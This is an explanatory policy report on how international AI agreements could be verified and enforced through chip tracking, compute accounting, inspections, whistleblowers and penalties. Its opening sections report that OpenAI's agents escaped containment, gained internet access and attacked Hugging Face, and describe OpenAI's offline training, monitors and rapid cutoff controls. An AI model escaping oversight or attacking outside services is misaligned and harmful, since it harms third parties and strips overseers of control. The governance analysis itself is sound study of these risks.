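Inspectors with free access to a data centre could probably detect a very large training run there. A run in a building they did not know about would be much harder to detect. Developers also need less computing power each year to produce a model of the same ability. No treaty limits training yet, but in 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their own work.

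### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It was the company's second pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had improved its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but that the improvements were insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

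Anthropic's promises concern work it has not yet begun. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful.

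An outsider would need different evidence to confirm each of these. To confirm OpenAI's pause, they would have to know what its chips were used for over the 11 days. Electricity use would not show this, because the company could have used the same chips to serve customers. To confirm Anthropic's delay, they would have to rule out a large run at every data centre the company owns or rents. The 14-day wait is the hardest to check, because staff are allowed to run the new model for safety tests but not for capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that an outsider would have to separate the company's own use from its customers' and account for all its computing power.

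No outside evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed any of the three. OpenAI has invited four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* dates from 16 November, more than six weeks after training resumed. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for them to monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power, which could reveal whether a large run had started.

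Each company also set its own terms and can change them at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Rivals are unlikely to hold back for long because of a promise they cannot check.

### Declared and undeclared computing

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, monitors must both check that AI chips are used as their owners declare and rule out undeclared uses. Perfect records from every declared data centre would not reveal a hidden one, just as verifying the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons did not reveal its Novichok.

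| Method | What it could show | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips are at each declared site | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Chips that report their location | Whether chips are in an approved place | Not yet secure against a determined state |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Yes, but only as a clue |
| Limits on data links | That a group of chips cannot join a large run | Nearly, with access to the site |
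| Network taps | Whether chips are doing the declared work | No |
| Security features in chips | Which programs a chip ran | Some exist, but not securely enough |
| Power sensors and re-run calculations | Whether the declared work accounts for all computing | No |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Yes, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. These may be hard to spot, especially if a cheater spreads the training over several small ones. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so monitors could start counting them at the factory.

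The simplest form of tracking needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips could also report their own location, as proposed for export controls. This would work only if nobody could extract the secret keys that identify them.

Monitors could then compare the number of chips made with the number found, much as the OPCW's experts compared Syria's raw materials with its declared weapons. If factories have made 5 million chips and inspectors can find 4.9 million, the missing 100,000 are only 2% of the total but enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips. Some of the missing chips will have broken and been scrapped, so the gap would not prove that anyone had a hidden data centre, just as Iraq's missing bombs did not prove that it had an arsenal.

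A register of chips created today would start out missing the many chips that smugglers have already moved into China. Inspectors would need the Chinese government's help to find most of them, and the owners would have good reasons not to come forward.

Satellites can help find the biggest sites. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a large electricity supply and rows of cooling equipment, which are easy to photograph. But the 10,000-chip run described in the first section needs only 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Even at a known site, a photograph cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

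### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors inside a data centre can see how many chips it has and how the cables connect them, but not what the chips did last month. New data soon overwrites old calculations in a chip's memory, whereas the walls of a chemical plant may hold traces of a chemical agent for years. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the work as it happens or rely on records.

Inspectors could measure electricity use closely. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while customers' requests arrive at irregular times. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reliably expose a government trying to mislead inspectors. They think it could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them record what each kind of work looks like on that hardware.

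Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how quickly data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a connection of only 10 megabits per second to anything else. That connection could send customers about 300,000 words or parts of words every second. To train a large model with other groups, however, the chips would have to exchange updates to the model's internal numbers. For a model with 100 billion of these numbers, stored in two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it would take almost two days, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.

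The 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations on their own. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such a system with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any secret code. Inspectors would still need regular access to check that nobody had added a faster connection. The limit would also become less effective if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

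Two further proposals would let monitors see much more. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the work the owner declared. Security features inside a chip could record which programs it ran. Some chips already have such features, which companies use to protect their data.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, neither intercepted data nor chip features would yet be reliable against a government determined to cheat. Researchers still need a way to confirm from intercepted data that a cluster did only the declared work. Chip features also require trust in the chip's maker. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a record from an American-designed chip unless Chinese engineers can check the design, and Americans would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip.

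Another design would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately.

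OpenAI can stop its own models quickly. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, under the controls in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A monitoring system halts a job if a model gets online, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This would help a company obey an order to stop, but an outsider would still need evidence that it had stopped.

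### Checking the records

*Compute accounting* means checking that the work a data centre declares adds up to all the work its chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If monitors can confirm what the chips were doing for 20 million of those hours, 1.6 million remain unexplained. At the speed assumed in the first section, that is enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The site could not have done a run of 10²⁶ operations alone, but 44 sites with similar gaps could have done it together. Power meters and other sensors would help monitors estimate the total work done, so that an owner could not simply claim the chips had been idle.

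Monitors also need to know that the declared work is genuine. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. A developer saves copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. The monitors choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get nearly the same result. If 50 of a record's 1,000 intervals are false, monitors who repeat 60 chosen at random, or 6% of the work, have a better than 95% chance of including at least one false interval.

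The developer could also give the monitors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy as training proceeds. This short code is calculated from the file and would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Monitors could then detect altered records, much as WADA did by comparing the Moscow laboratory's data with an earlier copy, but without receiving the model itself. If the developer kept the full records, monitors could examine them again when they had better methods, as anti-doping agencies do with stored samples.

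To repeat the calculations, however, the monitors need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. They would have to use a computer centre that both sides trust to check the work without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Researchers also still need better ways to recognise records designed to pass a partial check.

#### How a company divides its chips

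*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for slowing AI companies down without stopping them. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and which code and data it used. The company would publish the share of its computing power used for capabilities research, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down, and most of the freed chips are used to serve customers.

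This requires a judgement about purpose, much as the chemical weapons ban does. An experiment on how a model reasons might make it both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge many borderline cases. They suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 other projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power each uses. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that computing power, the 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise it from its description.

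Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to manipulate the figures. With more thorough auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6%. That margin is small enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to rule out a single forbidden run. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

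### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interview AI researchers now, without waiting for new hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18%. A government could lower both chances by picking its most loyal engineers.

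AI systems have begun to automate the work of building their successors, so a forbidden training run may now need fewer human engineers and have fewer potential whistleblowers. Because of this automation, Anthropic's measurements of its own research include how much of the work AI does.

Insiders can also take a long time to be heard. The public learned of Russia's doping scheme four years after Vitaly Stepanov first wrote to WADA, whereas a training run can finish in weeks. A report that arrives after a year might still lead to a penalty, but it could not prevent the model from being built. Intelligence agencies may learn of a run sooner, but if they keep their evidence secret, other governments may doubt the claim, as they did when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

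### Why a fixed compute limit weakens over time

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds to reach the limit, so monitors would have about 290 days to notice the run.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. After one year at that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the same cluster could train it in 48 days. A cheater could instead use a sixth of the chips for the original 290 days.

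| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1,700 | 2.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 280 | 0.4 megawatts |

The last row assumes that progress continues at the same rate, which is far from certain. Some improvements may also help large runs more than small ones, and a secret project might not know the best methods. But even one year of such progress matters, because the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are for overseeing thousands of chips running for several months. A 48-day run or a cluster of 1,700 chips is at or beyond the edge of that range.

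Shorter runs also give inspectors fewer opportunities to detect them. If each monthly visit has a 20% chance of detecting a forbidden run and the visits are independent, nine visits during a 290-day run have an 87% chance of detecting it. A 48-day run would coincide with only one or two visits, so the chance of detection would be 20% or 36%.

Even parties that obeyed a fixed limit could keep making progress. A permitted run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would have needed six times as many a year earlier. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit by about 14% a month.

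#### Most of the 2026 Claude models were under 10²⁶

A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would probably already miss much advanced development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that some of these models advanced the frontier.

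Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion about regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than its competitors because, in his view, Anthropic trains models more efficiently. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

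Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but sixfold algorithmic progress each year would offset the change in about 15 months. A lower threshold would also cover more lawful runs, so monitors would have more runs to check and probably more false alarms.

Kaplan's disclosure prompted an argument about whether compute limits can work. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract attention might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had described only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that one of these, Fable 5.0, needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶.

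Nesov's figures are guesses, but the distinction matters. A limit can still work if the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models. But even by Nesov's numbers, a limit that would have stopped Fable 5.0 when it was new would be three times too high to stop a copy made with the newer methods.

#### Limiting what a model can do

An agreement could instead limit a model's measured ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

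Better algorithms would not weaken this kind of limit in the same way, because it applies to the result of training rather than the computing power used. But loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. Loss is also harder to observe from outside. Monitors can count chips by visiting a data centre, but to measure loss they need to test the model itself and confirm that it is the one the company trained.

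### How a training run differs from a nuclear test

A large training run needs thousands of scarce chips, draws megawatts of power and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is over in an instant, a training run lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors have time to visit while the violation is still happening.

A forbidden training run is harder to identify from its outside effects than an underground nuclear test is. Stations in other countries can record the waves from an underground explosion, which differ from those of most earthquakes. But a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers, and monitors usually have to be inside to tell the difference. Seismologists also worry about mistaking a small test for a mining blast, but a country has far more busy computers than blasts the size of a large bomb.

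The test-ban network's threshold of about 500 tonnes also means roughly the same thing from year to year, because a given explosion in a given rock always shakes the ground equally hard. In AI, the training run needed to reach a given capability gets smaller as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the run would need 36 times less computation after two years. That is similar to the reduction from testing a nuclear weapon in a large cavity in hard rock, which can make the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, but it would happen without anyone trying to hide a run, because developers pursue efficiency for commercial reasons.

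Much of that progress comes from experiments far smaller than the final run. Researchers can test a new training method on a few hundred chips, as many as a university or drug company may use. Lifland warns that if an agreement delays large runs but leaves this research alone, unused improvements will pile up. When the delay ends or somebody breaks the agreement, the next model could suddenly be far more capable than the last. Anthropic's delay carries this risk because its smaller-scale research continues. To prevent it, monitors would also have to check this research, which means classifying thousands of small jobs instead of looking for one big one.

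Copying a finished model takes even less computing power. A model with a trillion internal numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals it, or downloads it after the developer publishes it, gets the result of a training run without performing one, so monitors looking for large runs will not detect it. Counting can reveal a theft of plutonium but not of a model, because the original model stays on the developer's computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models inside well-protected, closely monitored data centres, though this cannot bring back a model that has already leaked.

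## Which inspection and penalty designs would suit an AI agreement?

An AI agreement could borrow most of its inspection rules from older regimes but would have to apply them much faster. Penalties are harder to borrow, because the agreement would matter most to the United States and China, and few penalties can hurt either of them enough to deter cheating.

### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the example limit in the previous section. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors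 at the data centre.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, because better methods would otherwise weaken the limit every year. Its drafters accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

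In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Each would get warning of what the other was building.

Researchers at an Uppsala University event in April 2026 started from the record of 33 arms control treaties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new international inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and visit a site when the data looked odd.

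Amodei proposes national laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each AI company with employee-like access. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who checks | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | An international body, the United States and China | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort |
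| Daley | No undeclared large runs | A jointly governed secretariat | More inspections, loss of market access |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Left open | A new international inspectorate | Left open |
| Amodei | Tests and waiting periods for companies | Auditors and evaluators inside companies | Government can block training |

Any of these rules has to be specific enough to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad aims into concrete claims. Nobody can verify a promise to develop AI responsibly, but monitors might be able to verify that no run at a certain data centre exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in March.

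The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has few provisions for inspection or penalties. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

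### Can the accused block an inspection?

A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues modeled their proposal on this system, but their inspections go ahead only if an executive council agrees by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. A formal finding of a violation also needs consensus, so a guilty council member would have to vote against itself.

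Requiring both countries' consent favours caution for training runs, because a run that needs approval does not start if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree. But if the two governments disagree about inspecting a suspected secret data centre, nobody visits it and any work there continues. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would still protect both from excessive requests.

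A government could still refuse to let inspectors in, as American law already allows the President to do if a chemical weapons inspection threatens national security. The treaty could treat a refusal as a violation, much as anti-doping rules punish athletes who refuse to give a sample. Other members would then not have to prove what the site contained.

Under the draft, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search vehicles that leave in the meantime. A cluster of 10,000 chips fills 1,250 servers if each holds eight, so its owner would struggle to remove them unseen. But the owner could delete the files on them in minutes. An inspection on suspicion is therefore better at finding undeclared chips than at showing how they were used. The draft sensibly makes it a violation to keep a large cluster at an undeclared site, whatever its owner uses it for.

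### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start automatically when monitoring data shows unusual computing. The data would come from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and companies that volunteer it. They argue that governments rarely request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, so verification should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse.

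Triggering inspections automatically would remove some of the reasons why no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would not have to reveal intelligence or fear a retaliatory request. But an automatic trigger can't make governments act on what inspectors find, which was the larger problem in Syria.

False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose they monitor 2,000 declared data centres and check the data from each once a week, which makes 104,000 checks a year. If one innocent week in 1,000 looks suspicious, there will be about 104 false alarms a year, and if one in 100 does, there will be more than 1,000. An alarm should therefore lead first to a demand for records, perhaps within two days, and to a visit only if the records do not explain it. If records cleared up nine alarms in ten, 104 alarms would lead to about ten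 visits.

A cheat who knows what triggers an inspection can stay just below the threshold, so the inspectorate should also choose some sites at random. Random visits would also make inspections less embarrassing, because outsiders could not tell whether the inspectorate suspected a site it visited. Neither triggered nor random inspections would help much with a hidden data centre that uses no more power than a factory, so governments and insiders would still need a way to report one.

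### Protecting model secrets

Inspectors who measure a training run may learn much more than its size. Daley lists what a rival could infer from monitoring data, including how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

Even very limited answers can reveal sensitive information when combined. Suppose that once a week a device tells monitors only whether a data centre is running a job above the limit. After a year, the 52 answers show when the company trains and how long its runs last. A rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to guess when the next model will be ready. It could also store the answers and study them later with better AI.

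Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears such inferences releases less data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

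One option is to let the inspected side check what monitors collect, keep and pass on, which Daley calls "filterability". Managed access would follow the same principle. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, amodo suggests that inspectors could check narrow claims without seeing a model's weights (its internal numbers), its training data or customers' data.

Cryptography may make this easier. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof covers only the computing it is applied to, so inspectors would still have to count the chips to know that no computing was left out. Daley also warns that nobody knows whether these methods would hold up against a determined state. Researchers have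 measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from a working treaty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has conflicting rules on who can get access to a company's models. It forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site, but its technical body can demand copies of a model, including the finished one. One article requires that body to share everything it receives with the United States and China, while another bars members from getting access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Drafters would have to settle which rule prevails, because no company will hand over its most valuable file if a rival government might receive it. Testing the model inside the owner's monitored data centre, which the draft also allows, would avoid the problem.

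### Who should do the checking?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss.

A US–Chinese agreement would therefore probably start with American and Chinese inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty offers a useful model. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count servers going in and out without learning what ran on them. If many countries joined, they would also need a neutral inspectorate.

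Good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 300 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, which is nearly three times the World Anti-Doping Agency's budget for 2027 but less than half the 2025 price of 10,000 H100 chips. The OPCW loses experienced staff because it makes its inspectors leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate would do better to move inspectors between sites than to dismiss them.

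### Stored records and whistleblowers

Records are easier to store for AI than for sport, because monitors need only the digital fingerprints of a model's saved copies. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so 1,000 of them take up 32 kilobytes, and both governments could hold a full set while the developer kept the copies themselves. Dong likewise argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold records of what their models do.

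The treaty would have to punish a developer that lost its training records, or a cheat could delete them and blame an accident. It would also need to set a date after which developers could destroy the records. Storing urine samples for ten years makes sense, but old training records are mainly useful for proving a violation, because the model already exists by then.

Whistleblowers can report violations sooner, and at sites that keep no honest records. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the tools for verifying developers' claims. Scher and colleagues would cancel secrecy agreements that prevent employees from reporting violations, offer informants and their families asylum, and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty.

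The draft leaves out rewards for informants because a government might see these as paying its citizens to betray it. Within one country, rewards like those proposed for chip smuggling cases would cause less trouble. Across borders, informants' safety is a bigger problem than rewards. The draft tells officials to protect informants' names, but it also sends all information to Washington and Beijing. If only 20 people know about a secret Chinese data centre, a report describing it may be enough for Beijing to identify the informant. The technical body should be able to withhold such a report from the accused government until the informant is safe.

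### What does a year's delay cost?

Those enforcing an AI agreement would have less time to react than those enforcing older regimes had. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

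| Delay | Example from a treaty or case | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Deadline for admitting inspectors in the draft AI treaty | 0.6% |
| 90 days | Longest gap between updates of its chip register | 1.8 times |
| 136 days | Longest test-ban inspection, including six days to arrive | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | From the first evidence of new CFC-11 production to a large fall in emissions | 10 times |
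| 2 years | From the first report about Toshiba Machine to stricter export checks | 100 times |

This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same speed, which becomes less likely over longer periods. If the doubling time were twice as long, a year would bring a threefold gain instead. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that can work ten times longer isn't necessarily ten times more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that development continues during the delay, so it fits an agreement to exchange warnings better than a general halt. Under a halt, only the cheat might make progress, and perhaps more slowly because it would have to hide.

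Detecting a secret training run quickly would matter even if AI progress slowed. Daley points out that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Suppose a secret run is worth 40 to a government and the other parties can impose a penalty of 30. If they stop the run before it finishes, the government gains nothing and loses 30, so the threat deters it when the chance of punishment exceeds 40/70, or 57%. If they act after it has copied the model, it keeps the 40, loses 30 and is still 10 ahead, so even certain punishment would not deter it.

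The draft treaty sets short deadlines for most steps. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has ordered an inspection. But the council has no deadline for deciding whether to order one, so two governments could spend a year arguing about whether to inspect. Letting the inspection go ahead automatically after a time limit would remove this delay.

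### Withdrawing chips and market access

Advanced chips seem ideal for a penalty that the violator can end by complying, because few companies make them and every AI developer wants them. Scher and colleagues would let the council demand that a violator give up chips. Under their proposal, only members could operate large clusters, which would also give countries a reason to join.

However, Washington cannot withdraw chips that it does not sell. It tightened limits on exports to China shortly before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Amodei wants to combine coordination on safety with continued export controls. That would limit China's computing power but leave Washington few chips to offer as a reward.

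If the United States did decide to sell China more chips, it could sell them in instalments. Suppose it licensed the sale of 50,000 chips every three months while China complied. If monitors found a violation after two deliveries, China would lose the rest but keep the 100,000 chips it already had. Access to rented computing in another country would be a safer reward, because the owner could cut it off the same day.

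China could not punish the United States in the same way, since American companies design the leading chips. It could instead restrict exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need and that are refined mostly in China. The Shenzhen talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, BigGo Finance reports. A later agreement could make such reductions depend on compliance, which would give both sides something to lose. Daley suggests a graduated response that might begin with more inspections and go on to suspend market access. A government may be reluctant to impose one enormous penalty for a doubtful or minor breach, so small steps are easier to carry out.

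The draft treaty also includes a rule meant to stop violators from escaping penalties by leaving. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before it left. North Korea's example suggests that a government determined to leave would ignore this rule. The rule would still help, because a refusal to give up the clusters would warn other members months before the withdrawal took effect.

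### Would the United States or China cheat?

Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. If either China or the United States kept its promise while the other secretly trained a much stronger model, the honest side could be worse off than without an agreement.

The length of the commitment limits this loss. If two countries agree to wait 60 days before a certain step, a cheat gains a lead of at most 60 days, which at METR's rate means a time horizon about 1.5 times as long. A secret programme during a 20-year halt could gain far more. This is a good reason to start with short commitments that the parties renew after successful inspections, even though a short wait leaves less time for safety work.

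Scher and colleagues also argue that cheating would not benefit the cheater, because superintelligent AI might escape its builder's control. This fear reduces *G* in the deterrence condition, but only for governments that share it, and those governments least need inspecting. A government that expects to control such a system might see a ban as its chance to get ahead.

Daley replies that if a technological lead lasts only a few months, both countries may gain more from reliable warnings than from hiding their work, even if neither fears extinction. Scher and colleagues provided some evidence for short leads in 2025, when they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. But Daley concedes that the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring if a large enough lead could give it a lasting advantage. AI that speeds up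 its own development might produce such a lead, and inspections cannot give countries a shared interest in restraint if they don't already have one.

#### Can any penalty bind a great power?

The United States and Russia have both left arms agreements, and no court or council can compel China or the United States to stay in one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would let any member respond to credible evidence of a violation without waiting for the agreement's council. That member could sabotage the violator's computers or bomb a data centre, but except in an emergency it would first have to try measures such as sanctions.

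The drafters cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and China do. The draft asks members not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while missiles are hitting its territory. The threat of force might deter a smaller country, but it would probably make the largest countries less willing to sign.

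Other countries can still put pressure on a great power by withholding something it wants, as they did with the Soviet Union in the dispute over its radar at Krasnoyarsk. But that dispute lasted six years, and a training run takes only months. To restrain the two leading AI powers, an agreement would have to rely mainly on early warning, which gives the other side time to protect itself or resume its own work. Early warning would not fully punish a cheat, but it would make a secret lead smaller and less certain.

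### Rules for companies

Governments have much more power over companies on their own territory than over each other. They can enter a data centre without another government's permission, seize its records and prosecute its managers. Anti-doping and export control rules are therefore better models for regulating companies than arms treaties are.

AI companies could file their plans in advance and accept visits without notice, as leading athletes do. A company that repeatedly failed to report large runs would break the rules even if nobody found a forbidden one. Strict liability would also help. If a cloud provider were responsible for any run on its chips that exceeded the limit, regulators would not have to prove that it knew what a customer was doing. They could give lighter penalties for honest mistakes, as sports panels do.

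American AI companies currently mostly check themselves. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

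Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A company can sincerely want safety and still prefer rules that suit its business, so it should not choose who inspects it.

The evaluators in Amodei's plan would work inside the company every day, so they could see far more than inspectors who visit occasionally. Their independence would depend on who chose them, paid them and could dismiss them. Scher and colleagues mention two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. A similar law for AI could require evaluators to be on site before a large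 run began. A regulator could choose the evaluators, and companies could pay for them through a levy.

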